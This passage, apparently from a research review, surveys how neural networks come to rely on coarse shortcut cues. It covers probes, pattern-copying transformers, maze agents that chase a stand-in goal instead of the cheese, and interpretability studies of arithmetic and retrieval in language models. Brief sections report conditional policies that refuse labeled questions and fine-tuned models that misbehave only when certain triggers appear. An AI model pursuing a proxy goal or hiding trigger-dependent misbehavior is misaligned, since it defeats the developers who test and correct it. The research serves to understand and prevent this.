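| 0.10 | 0.579 | 0.569 | 0.049 | 0.659 |
| 0.25 | 0.720 | 0.552 | 0.099 | 0.661 |
| 0.50 | 0.840 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.657 |
| 0.75 | 0.913 | 0.449 | 0.293 | 0.627 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.855 | 0.356 |
| 1.00, degraded images | 0.836 | 0.056 | 0.773 | 0.129 |

At a match rate of 0.10, the texture does not help predict the label, since one texture in ten would match by chance. As the rate rises to 1.00, accuracy on conflict images falls from 0.569 to 0.114, while accuracy on matched images rises from 0.579 to 1.000. A developer who tested only on matched images would therefore prefer the probe that is least accurate on conflict images with undegraded pictures.

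Most of the loss comes at the end. Going from 0.10 to 0.75 costs 0.120 on conflict images, and going from 0.75 to 1.00 costs another 0.335. This is partly because the last step adds a lot of information. Park and colleagues give the information that the texture carries about the label, in bits, as

log₂K + p × log₂p + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1)),

where p is the match rate and K the number of classes. With ten classes, this is 0 bits at 0.10, 1.72 at 0.75 and 3.32 at 1.00. Even so, the loss per bit is three times as large in the last step. At 0.75, a quarter of the training images are conflict cases that penalize a texture rule, and at 1.00 there are none.

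Some reliance on texture is reasonable when it matches the object in 75% of training images. Texture alone would give the correct answer for those images, whereas the probes trained with uninformative texture recognized only 57% of objects shown with a conflicting texture. The probes trained at 75% therefore faced something close to a structural conflict, even though the object itself always indicated the correct answer.

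The last column shows how well the probes recognized objects without a texture over them, which the conflict images cannot measure. This accuracy fell little up to a match rate of 0.75. Even at 1.00 it was 0.356, about three times the accuracy on conflict images. The probes had learned something about the objects, but a conflicting texture usually outweighed it.

When the training match rate was 0.75, the cues must have agreed more often in the matched test set than in the training set. Park and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.913 on the matched test images. If a quarter of them had been conflict images, on which accuracy was 0.449, overall accuracy could have been at most 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.449 = 0.862. If the cues agreed in all the matched test images, accuracy on new images with the training match rate would be about 0.80.

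Research on early blindness suggested to Park and colleagues that poor image quality might protect a model from shortcuts. The row for degraded images shows that it did not. The texture still predicted the label perfectly, and the probes could hardly recognize objects even without it. Probes on the same vision transformer scored 0.894 on matched images after training at a match rate of 0.50, and 0.891 after training on degraded images with a perfectly predictive texture. On conflict images, they scored 0.725 and 0.037, respectively.

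Park and colleagues also changed how strongly the texture showed, which affects its availability. When the texture always matched in training, the probes followed it on 60.3% of conflict images at a strength of 0.15 and on 90.3% at 0.50. When the texture was uninformative, the same increase in strength made little difference, raising the share from 3.3% to 5.6%.

### Frozen features and full training

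A probe cannot change the features it receives, so the probe results show how easily a developer can fit a shortcut classifier to existing features. They do not show which features a network would learn from such data. To study this, Park and colleagues also trained all the weights of two convolutional networks, first at a set match rate and then on "shortcut-rich" data, in which texture predicted the label very well. The table gives the networks' accuracy on conflict images and, in parentheses, the share of those images on which they followed texture.

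| Early match rate | Before shortcut-rich training | After 1 epoch | After 48 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.305 (0.068) | 0.047 (0.827) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 0.25 | 0.243 (0.290) | 0.017 (0.941) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 0.50 | 0.154 (0.558) | 0.006 (0.981) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 0.75 | 0.088 (0.747) | 0.002 (0.994) | 0.000 (1.000) |
| 1.00 | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.000 (1.000) | 0.000 (1.000) |

At an early match rate of 0.75, these networks followed texture on 75% of conflict images, compared with 29% for the probes. This is likely because most of the probes used features that already separated objects, whereas the full networks had to learn to recognize objects while an easier cue was available.

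The benefit of a low match rate also disappeared quickly. One pass (epoch) through the shortcut-rich data cut the best accuracy on conflict images from 0.305 to 0.047, and after 48 epochs all the networks followed texture every time. A developer who removes a coarse cue from the early training data therefore has to keep it out of later data too.

With handwritten digits, the effect of early training lasted longer. After one epoch of similar fine-tuning, a small convolutional network got 63% of conflict cases right if its early match rate had been 0.25, but 3% if it had been 1.00. For a small attention-based network, the figures were 95% and 48%. Digits are easier to recognize than photographed objects, which may be why the shape rule lasted longer, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

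### Words that always play the same role

A low match rate helps by adding training examples in which the cues disagree. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, found that varied data can also keep a model from relying on a coarse cue that is always right in training. The induction-head theorem implies the same for a simpler task.

They trained transformers to continue a pattern. The model sees three words, the third of which repeats one of the first two, and then two new words. It has to repeat the matching one:

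cat dog cat sun moon → sun

cat dog dog sun moon → moon

The precise cue is whether the third word equals the first or the second. Li and Webb created a coarse cue by restricting some words to one role. With a *role-token bias* of 100%, every word has the same role throughout training. For example, *cat* and *sun* might always come first in their group, and *dog* and *moon* second. A model can then skip the comparison and copy the fourth word if the third is a "first" word, or the fifth if it isn't.

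To distinguish the rules, Li and Webb reversed the roles:

dog cat dog moon sun → moon

The comparison still gives *moon*. The shortcut gives *sun*, because *dog* was always a "second" word in training.

With a vocabulary of 100 words, models trained without bias passed this test, and models trained with 100% bias failed it. With larger vocabularies, models passed at every level of bias, even at 100%, where the shortcut was always right in training. The shortcut requires a separate association for each word, much as the positional shortcut required a separate link for each gap length.

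Li and Webb also intervened inside the models, replacing the average activity for one pattern with that for the other. If a model represents the pattern separately from the words, its answer should switch. The answer switched in 98% of trials without role-token bias and almost never at 100% bias. The drop probably occurs only with small vocabularies, since models with larger ones passed the reversed test. In a separate experiment without role-token bias, the answer switched in 0% of trials with 50 words and close to 100% with 500 or more.

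The architecture mattered less than the data. Plain multilayer networks without attention, the mechanism that lets transformers compare positions, showed the same dependence on bias and vocabulary size, but they needed about twice as many training steps to reach full accuracy.

### The same data with different random seeds

When a task is underspecified, chance can decide which rule a model learns. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of parentheses. Every valid string in training had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and also nested them properly. Every invalid string broke both conditions. A model could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. The string

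())(

is a conflict case, because the counts are equal but the nesting is wrong.

All the models classified at least 99% of ordinary test strings correctly. On conflict cases, 66 models always gave the answer that counting implies, and 28 gave the nesting answer at least 90% of the time. The other 176 fell in between, some of them close to pure counting. The number of layers, the penalty on large weights, and chance all affected the outcome. In the most extreme cases, changing only the starting weights, or only the order of the training examples, shifted accuracy on conflict cases by more than 90 percentage points.

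Eighteen of the models in between followed a rule that the researchers had not built into the task. They accepted conflict strings that began with an opening parenthesis and rejected the rest. This rule would be right on only about 75% of ordinary strings, so the models could not have been using it there. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of strings. A coarse cue can thus affect a model's answers after a distribution shift even if it had no visible effect before.

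*Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) found similar variation in a grammar task, using 50 random seeds for each mix of training data. The model has to turn a statement into a question by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" should become "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A cruder rule moves the first auxiliary verb and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in training.

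Every run was perfect on sentences of the training type. On conflict cases, some runs kept switching between the rules, while those that settled ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy. How often runs learned the correct rule depended on data from another task, in which the models copied statements. All 50 runs failed to learn it when none of the copied statements had a clause inside the subject, such as "who doesn't sing", but most runs learned it when every statement had one. Copying a statement never directly penalizes the wrong rule for forming questions, so training data can influence which cue a model uses without containing conflict cases for the task itself.

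These results differ from those of Scimeca and colleagues, whose networks preferred color from every starting point. Chance probably matters more when the competing rules are about equally easy to learn. Testing a single trained model then gives little evidence of what the same training procedure would produce next time.

### Agents that learn a stand-in for the goal

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from rewards, can learn to follow a coarse cue instead of pursuing its intended goal. In CoinRun, the agent headed for the right-hand end of the level instead of the coin. Langosco and colleagues prevented this by placing the coin away from that end in 2% of the training levels.

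Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied smaller shares of training cases in which the cues disagree. Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for finding cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner earns an average reward at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may produce this mouse. They prove that this failure is possible for stand-in goals in general, but the theorem doesn't give its probability.

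The remedy uses *regret*, the difference between the most reward any agent could get in a level and the reward this agent gets. *Minimax expected regret* training is meant to find the agent with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses the levels. The adversary can choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner, so a mouse that ignores the cheese may now lose as much as 1 in reward instead of 0.01.

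An agent that sees the whole level could act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible regret is zero. An agent within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has an expected regret of at most 0.01 on every mix of levels available to the adversary, including any mix it meets after training.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated environments. They set the share of training levels that separate the goal from its stand-in to values between 0.001% and 10%, as well as to 0% and 100%. In ordinary training, the agent practiced on levels drawn at random from this fixed mix.

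| Environment | Goal | Stand-in | Levels that separate them | Share at which ordinary training worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | Ten keys and three chests, instead of three keys and ten chests | About 10% |

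They then trained agents with two approximations of the adversary. One stores levels with high estimated regret and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes random edits to those levels. Replaying levels resembles copying conflict cases, and editing them can add new variants.

In the corner maze, both methods worked when 1% of the levels separated the goals, while ordinary training needed 10%. ACCEL did best when the researchers gave it the exact regret. It then worked in all three environments at every share of these levels above zero, down to one in 100,000.

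Calculating the exact regret required a program that could solve every level, which is rarely available for realistic tasks. The practical version instead treated the highest reward the agent had ever obtained in a level as the highest possible. If the agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests, its estimated regret is zero when it opens one again, so the adversary gains nothing by showing it that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

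Replay cannot help the adversary if the training mix contains no levels that separate the goals. In that case, ACCEL succeeded only when its edits could create such levels. The method relies on correct rewards in these rare levels, where a designer may not have thought carefully about what the agent should do.

Dorn, Alex and Krueger found in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that the choice between them was often hard to explain.

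### Selecting among policies a model already has

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, apply a similar idea to language models. A policy is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy behaves differently on different kinds of prompts. They model a language model as a weighted mixture:

probability of a response = w₁ × probability under policy 1 + w₂ × probability under policy 2 + …

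If reinforcement learning changes only the weights, it will select the policy that earns the most reward on the training tasks, whatever that policy does elsewhere.

To test this, the researchers first taught Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, to imitate two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labeled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labeled "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. The model learned to respond as each of them about half the time. The researchers then rewarded it for correct answers to questions labeled A.

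Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65. On questions labeled B, it fell from 0.40 to zero, because the model now almost always responded as Alice. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge to answer them. Every rewarded question carried the label A, so the training data fit both a policy of answering everything and a policy of answering only when that label appears. Rewarding answers to questions labeled B instead had the opposite effect.

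The mathematics of the mixture also describes policies that earn equal rewards. If each weight is proportional to e^η, gradient ascent changes η at the rate

w × (the policy's reward − the average reward).

A policy with a larger weight therefore gains faster than an equally good one with a smaller weight. Suppose three policies start with weights of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the first two earn a reward of 1 while the third earns 0. By the time the third has fallen to 1%, the first has risen to 78% and the second has fallen to 21%. Training can thus strengthen an existing preference for one cue even when another earns the same reward.

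A similar pattern appeared when researchers taught a model three policies, each of which answered questions labeled up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The 2024 cutoff policy supplied 80% of the training examples, the 2025 policy 15% and the 2026 policy 5%. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labeled 2025, the 2025 and 2026 policies earned the same reward, but the model used the 2025 policy 81% of the time. It switched to the 2026 policy only after they rewarded answers to questions labeled 2026, and then used it 96% of the time.

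Accuracy on questions labeled 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The design guaranteed this, since all three policies refused those questions. The result illustrates how repeated updates could fail to prepare a model for new conditions, but it does not show whether a model that had never learned such refusals would develop them.

Within this design, the selection effect held with 20 policies, with models of up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels. Barzdukas and colleagues found it harder to make several of these changes at once. They also installed the mixture deliberately, so their results don't show how often ordinary training produces one.

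Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it misbehave more widely. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that three proposed remedies reduced or eliminated this wider misbehavior on existing tests, but that after common remedies a model can still misbehave when its context contains certain triggers.

### From small models to large ones

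These experiments vary how often the cues agree and keep everything else fixed, so they provide good evidence that agreement between cues causes models to rely on the coarse one. Their numerical thresholds are much less likely to apply to other models. Even across three similar maze environments, ordinary training needed between about 1% and 10% of levels to separate the cues.

Large models also learn from data in which nobody knows all the cues or their match rates. Even in the small studies, the face classifiers apparently used an unlabeled cue, and the parentheses models followed a rule other than the two the researchers had planned to compare. A test that puts two known cues in conflict could miss a third in the same way.

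A large model usually starts a new task with features from earlier training. Park and colleagues' probes on pretrained networks are closer to this situation than their fully trained networks are. But developers often adjust the pretrained weights too, and the experiments with full training suggest that even a short period of shortcut-rich data could then undo earlier gains. Park and colleagues did not test this on a large pretrained model.

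The random seed may matter less in larger models. Li and colleagues say that increasing model size reduces the seed's effect without eliminating it. Researchers can train 270 small transformers to measure this effect, but few could afford to train that many frontier language models.

A large model may rely more on shortcuts than a small one. Li and Webb compared transformers with about 0.5 million and 86 million parameters on the pattern task, with a vocabulary of 50 words. When the larger model first became accurate, the internal intervention never switched its answers, which suggests that it was using word statistics. It developed the more abstract solution only after about 6.5 times as many steps. The smaller model learned the task more slowly, but by the time it was accurate, the intervention switched its answers in 96% of trials. Li and Webb suggest that the smaller model lacked the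 capacity for the statistical shortcut.

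## How models combine precise and approximate mechanisms internally

Li and Webb's larger transformer gave correct answers but apparently relied on word statistics, which only an intervention inside the model revealed. Researchers use similar methods to study how full-sized language models handle multiple sources of information at once. In several cases, they have found a precise mechanism and an approximate one contributing to the same answer.

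### Reading and changing internal states

A transformer splits a prompt into tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token position. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Feed-forward blocks, which contain thousands of units called neurons, transform the state at each position separately. The model produces its next word from the state at the last position.

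A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these states to predict a property of the input, such as whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the states contain that information in an easily accessible form, although the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information. Researchers run the model on one prompt, save part of its internal state, and insert it while the model processes a second prompt. If the answer shifts toward the one for the first prompt, the inserted part carries information the model uses. In a related test, *ablation*, they set a component's activity to zero or to its average and measure what the model can no longer do.

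### Two paths to one sum

*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, includes an account of how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. The researchers built a "replacement model", which substitutes more interpretable parts for the feed-forward blocks, and traced how its internal signals influence one another. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

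- An approximate path combines "a number near 36" with "a number near 60" and produces "a sum near 92".
- An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and produces "ends in 5", as if from a memorized addition table for single digits.

The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The exact path alone would narrow the answer only to numbers ending in 5, such as 75, 85, 95 and 105. If the model takes the candidate nearest to its estimate, the estimate can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so the answer would be wrong by ten. A mistake in the exact path, such as "ends in 4", would give 94, which is wrong by only one.

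The two paths therefore provide different information, unlike the cues in the fever clinic. The thermometer and the flush both indicate whether a patient has a fever, so a model can use one in place of the other. The last digits of 36 and 59 determine the last digit of the sum but give no information about its size, so a model that lost either path would usually get the sum wrong.

The last-digit signals also appear in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. Anthropic's researchers found one active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model predicted the year as 1995. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the prediction again requires adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When the researchers replaced the signal for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. This intervention is stronger evidence than the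 traced paths, which describe an approximation of the model. When the researchers asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, its explanation described the school method of carrying the one rather than this mechanism.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found many more than two contributions to a sum. They studied four open language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as

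226 − 68 =

Researchers patched each component in turn with its activity from an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probability of each answer changed. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where feed-forward blocks in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Consistent with this, linear probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onward. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for these blocks to compute the answers.

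Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to a property of a single input number, such as whether the first number is even. No single pattern identifies 158 as the answer, but a combination can. For example, if a second neuron raised the scores of answers that end in 8 and a third raised those of answers between 140 and 165, 158 would be the only answer whose score all three raised.

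Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". It resembles tallying or weighted addition more than take-the-best, because every rule that applies adds to the score and none ends the search. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of pattern. When the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. Other neurons still supported the right answer, which partly explains why accuracy did not fall further. Switching off neurons chosen to fit a particular problem reduced accuracy much more. In the model Pythia 6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced it almost to zero.

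Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. More neurons matched the problems it got wrong, though their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. The sample is small, but it suggests that counting how many rules apply to a problem would be a poor way to predict whether the model will fail.

The Pythia model's developers had released copies from different stages of its training, so the researchers could also check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one, and the heuristics accumulated gradually. At earlier stages, the heuristics that survived to the end already provided an average of 79% of all the heuristics' contribution. The earliest copy they examined could already do arithmetic well, so the comparison can't show how the first heuristics arose.

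### A bag or a calculator?

Later studies found more structure in how models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix. A number's position along the helix indicates its size, while its position around the helix repeats at regular intervals, as last digits do. They suggested that a model adds two numbers by combining their helices into the helix of the sum.

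*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model converts August to 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14 with the same mechanism it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle move six steps around it. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that take part in all the tasks they tested.

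Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the mechanism in plainer terms. (Goodfire is a company that studies the internals of AI models.) The model represents a number as positions on several circles, each of which gives the remainder after division by a different number. It then adds the remainders on each circle separately. For 36 + 59, the calculation looks like this:

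| Circle | 36 | 59 | Sum | Angle between neighboring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after dividing by 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 180° |
| Remainder after dividing by 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 72° |
| Remainder after dividing by 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 | 36° |
| Remainder after dividing by 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 | 3.6° |

The largest circle alone could give the answer if the model read it perfectly. But neighboring numbers are so close together on it that an error of 5 degrees shifts the result by more than one. The same error makes no difference on the smaller circles. Goodfire suggests that this may be why the model has them, although the question is still open. The model combines a rough estimate of size with exact information about remainders, much as the two paths in Claude do.

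The circles and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that responds to one position on the circle of ten is active for sums with a particular last digit, so it also follows a simple rule about the result. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such periodic signals, found in earlier research, are only part of a more complex mechanism. The two accounts differ on how organized the rules are, which affects what to expect on new tasks. A shared adding mechanism can serve any task that the model turns into a sum, while a collection of separate rules gives little reason to expect success on a task that none of them covers.

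The model reuses the same neurons for months, days and plain numbers, which favors the more organized account, at least for addition in this one model. Nikankin and colleagues' evidence covers four operations and four models, so the newer result doesn't overturn it. Goodfire also acknowledges as a weakness that its researchers had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to change the model's answers by moving its state around them.

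### Finding the right item in a list

A model also has more than one way to find the answer to a question about a list. In a prompt from *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

They distinguish three mechanisms, all of which lead to "tea":

- The *positional mechanism* uses the fact that Tim is in the fourth group and retrieves the food or drink from the fourth group.
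- The *lexical mechanism* retrieves whatever is in the same group as the word "Tim".
- The *reflexive mechanism* follows a pointer to the word "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" A transformer can't attend to later words, so when it processes "Tim", it can't store the connection to "tea" there for the lexical mechanism to use. It needs an earlier step that finds a pointer to "Tim".

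Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the model on a second prompt to separate the mechanisms. In this prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

Researchers saved the model's internal state at the last position of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves the answer, and inserted it at the same point while the model processed the first prompt. The model then had to search the first list using information from the second question, and each mechanism gives a different result.

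| Information in the inserted state | What it retrieves from the first list | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: second group | Joe's item | jam |
| Word: "Ann" | Ann's item | ale |
| Pointer to "pie" | The word "pie" | pie |
| Nothing the model uses | Tim's item, as before | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the inserted state might contain the finished answer to the second question rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the first list. A finished answer would make the model say "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing to refer to. The model did not say "cod" with this state inserted, but it did when they inserted the state from one layer later, after retrieval. This is good evidence that the earlier state holds a pointer.

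Earlier research had mostly used lists of two or three groups, for which the positional mechanism explains the answers well. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20. The positional mechanism still dominated for the first and last groups, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the indicated position, so the mechanism still gave an approximate location. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each pointed to a single group. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer was the first item in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer was the last. The researchers found this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

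They then fitted a formula that gives each group in the list a score:

score of group i = positional weight × height at i of a bell curve centered on the indicated position
+ lexical weight, if the lexical mechanism points to group i
+ reflexive weight, if the reflexive mechanism points to group i.

The bell curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again at the end. Suppose that for group 10 of 20 it adds 2.0 to the correct group's score, 1.8 to the groups on either side, 1.2 to the next two and nothing to the rest. If the model makes probabilities proportional to e^score, as is usual, the correct group has only an 18% probability. Adding a lexical contribution of 3 to its score raises this to 81%.

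Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a 0-to-1 measure of similarity between probability distributions.

| Mechanisms in the formula | Answer is first in its group | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
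| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula reaches an average similarity of 0.95, which the researchers describe as 95% agreement. This score measures how well the formula reproduces the model's probabilities during patching, not how often the model answers correctly. Removing the positional term lowers the similarity considerably, even though position alone explains little in the middle of the list. A formula that uses only the exact position does worse than one that treats all groups alike, because it assigns all the probability to a single group that is often wrong.

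This reverses the fallback in the fever clinic, where a coarse cue takes over when the precise one is missing. Here, sharper signals compensate where the positional signal is broad and fails. The model adds all three signals rather than switching between them, and they can strengthen or weaken one another when they point to nearby groups.

The compensation depends on the length of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted irrelevant sentences, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The mixture hardly changed even when the text became ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal became more diffuse. With 10,000 extra tokens, the positional signal carried almost no information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. The researchers suggest this could explain why language models often overlook information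 in the middle of long texts.

### Heuristics as building blocks

In the retrieval task, all three mechanisms lead to the right answer. When a heuristic sometimes leads to the wrong answer, a model might contain one circuit for the heuristic and another for the correct rule, and training might determine which one it uses. Researchers have used this idea to explain *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and much later begins to answer new ones correctly. The idea also fits LaBonte and Muthukumar's network, which split into separate parts for the rule and the shortcut.

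Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested the idea on BERT, an early language model. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences that share many words often do follow from each other in the training data, so word overlap is a useful coarse cue. It fails on pairs such as these:

The doctor advised the president.

The president advised the doctor.

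During training, BERT soon did well on ordinary pairs but only much later began to recognize that swapped sentences like these don't follow. By the end, it got 86.7% of the swapped pairs right, but only about 33% of some other kinds of conflict case.

If separate circuits were competing, a small part of the network should contain the correct rule without the heuristic. Bhaskar and colleagues looked for such parts, using 12 random seeds, by *pruning*, which removes as many attention heads as possible while keeping the network's ordinary answers almost unchanged. With half of the components removed, the networks' accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed within 3 points of the full model's, but their accuracy on one type of conflict case ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, the networks still got about three quarters of ordinary pairs right but failed almost all conflict cases.

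Nine attention heads appeared in all of these networks, including those that followed the heuristic completely. Bhaskar and colleagues call them the *heuristic core*. Four of the nine connect words that occur in both sentences, which a model must do to measure overlap. All nine were already present before BERT began to get conflict cases right.

If these heads belonged to a rival circuit, removing them should help the model. It did the opposite.

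| Heads removed | Ordinary pairs | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| One head in layer 4 | 82.9% | 45.4% |
| That head and two others from the core | 80.4% | 3.6% |

The model needs the core to recognize swapped sentences, which makes sense because finding the words that two sentences share is a natural first step toward checking whether their order has changed. As BERT improved on conflict cases, the smallest part of the network that could match the full model on them also grew. In grokking, this part shrinks because a compact rule replaces a large amount of memorization. Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT learned to handle conflict cases by adding attention heads that use the output of the heuristic heads.

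A developer therefore can't always remove a heuristic by deleting the parts that compute it. Pruning a model to reduce the compute it needs can also destroy its ability to handle conflict cases while ordinary test scores hardly change. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that models with more than about 7 billion parameters may learn differently. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result shows that some networks can develop separate parts, so neither account applies to every network.

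### Information that the answer doesn't use

A model can contain the information it needs and still give the wrong answer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes this by dividing the judge's side of Brunswik's lens into two lenses. In the first, *encoding*, the model turns the cues in a text into an internal state, and in the second, *readout*, it turns that state into an answer. Researchers can examine both stages in an open language model, whereas with human judges they can usually only infer the readout from the answers.

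Laubrock compared six base models, which had learned only to predict text, with versions that had gone through *post-training*, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters, and each had to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were short chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries.

The study uses d′ to measure how well a judge distinguishes AI text from human text. It depends on how often, across pairs of one AI and one human text, the judge finds the AI text more AI-like. A d′ of 0 corresponds to 50% of pairs, the rate expected by chance. A d′ of 1.35 corresponds to 83%, and −0.81 to 28%. A negative d′ means the judge treats signs of human writing as signs of AI. A general tendency to answer "human" can't produce a negative value, because it affects both texts equally.

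Linear probes separated the texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries, but the models' answers were often near or below chance. After post-training, Gemma 3 12B scored −0.81 on the chats and Qwen3 8B scored −1.01 on the newspaper segments. Because many models gave nearly all texts the same answer, Laubrock calculated these scores from the probabilities of the two possible answers, so they measure how a model ranked the texts rather than how many it labeled wrongly.

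Laubrock also calculated G, the matching index from the lens model equation, for 34 properties of the chat messages. It was negative in most of the post-trained models: −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B, −0.61 for Qwen3 and −0.57 for Apertus, an open Swiss model, after the first stage of post-training. These models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and difficult sentences as signs of AI, but the AI messages in this collection used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype from descriptions of earlier AI writing. Many of the properties are correlated, so the analysis can't show which of them caused the answers.

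Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons with the same prompt, by an average of 0.34. Patching helped locate the change in two of the models. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model scored 0.43 and its fine-tuned version −0.04. Inserting the base model's layer 16 states for the text into the fine-tuned model changed the score only slightly, to −0.11. Inserting the base model's states for the question that followed the text raised it to 0.41, almost the base model's score. By the middle of the network, then, the difference was in how the model processed the question. In earlier layers, the states for the text also contributed in Apertus, so post-training had changed the encoding of the text at least slightly.

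### Negation and a small set of labels

Other researchers cannot rerun the authorship tests on the same texts because the students had not yet been asked for permission to publish their messages, the newspaper articles are confidential, and the textbook summaries are copyrighted. Laubrock therefore repeated the main analyses on public data, using statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China."

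Here post-training had the opposite effect. Probes perfectly distinguished true from false negated statements in all six base models, but several models' answers did not reflect this. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, they scored 3.36 and 4.54, the highest possible value. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the statements perfectly.

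A further probe suggests that the coarse cue responsible was whether the city and country belong together. Laubrock trained the probe on simple statements without "not", such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it labeled true negated statements false and false ones true. It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country match, which agrees with the truth in every simple statement but conflicts with it in every negated one. Laubrock did not test whether the models' answers to individual statements followed this cue.

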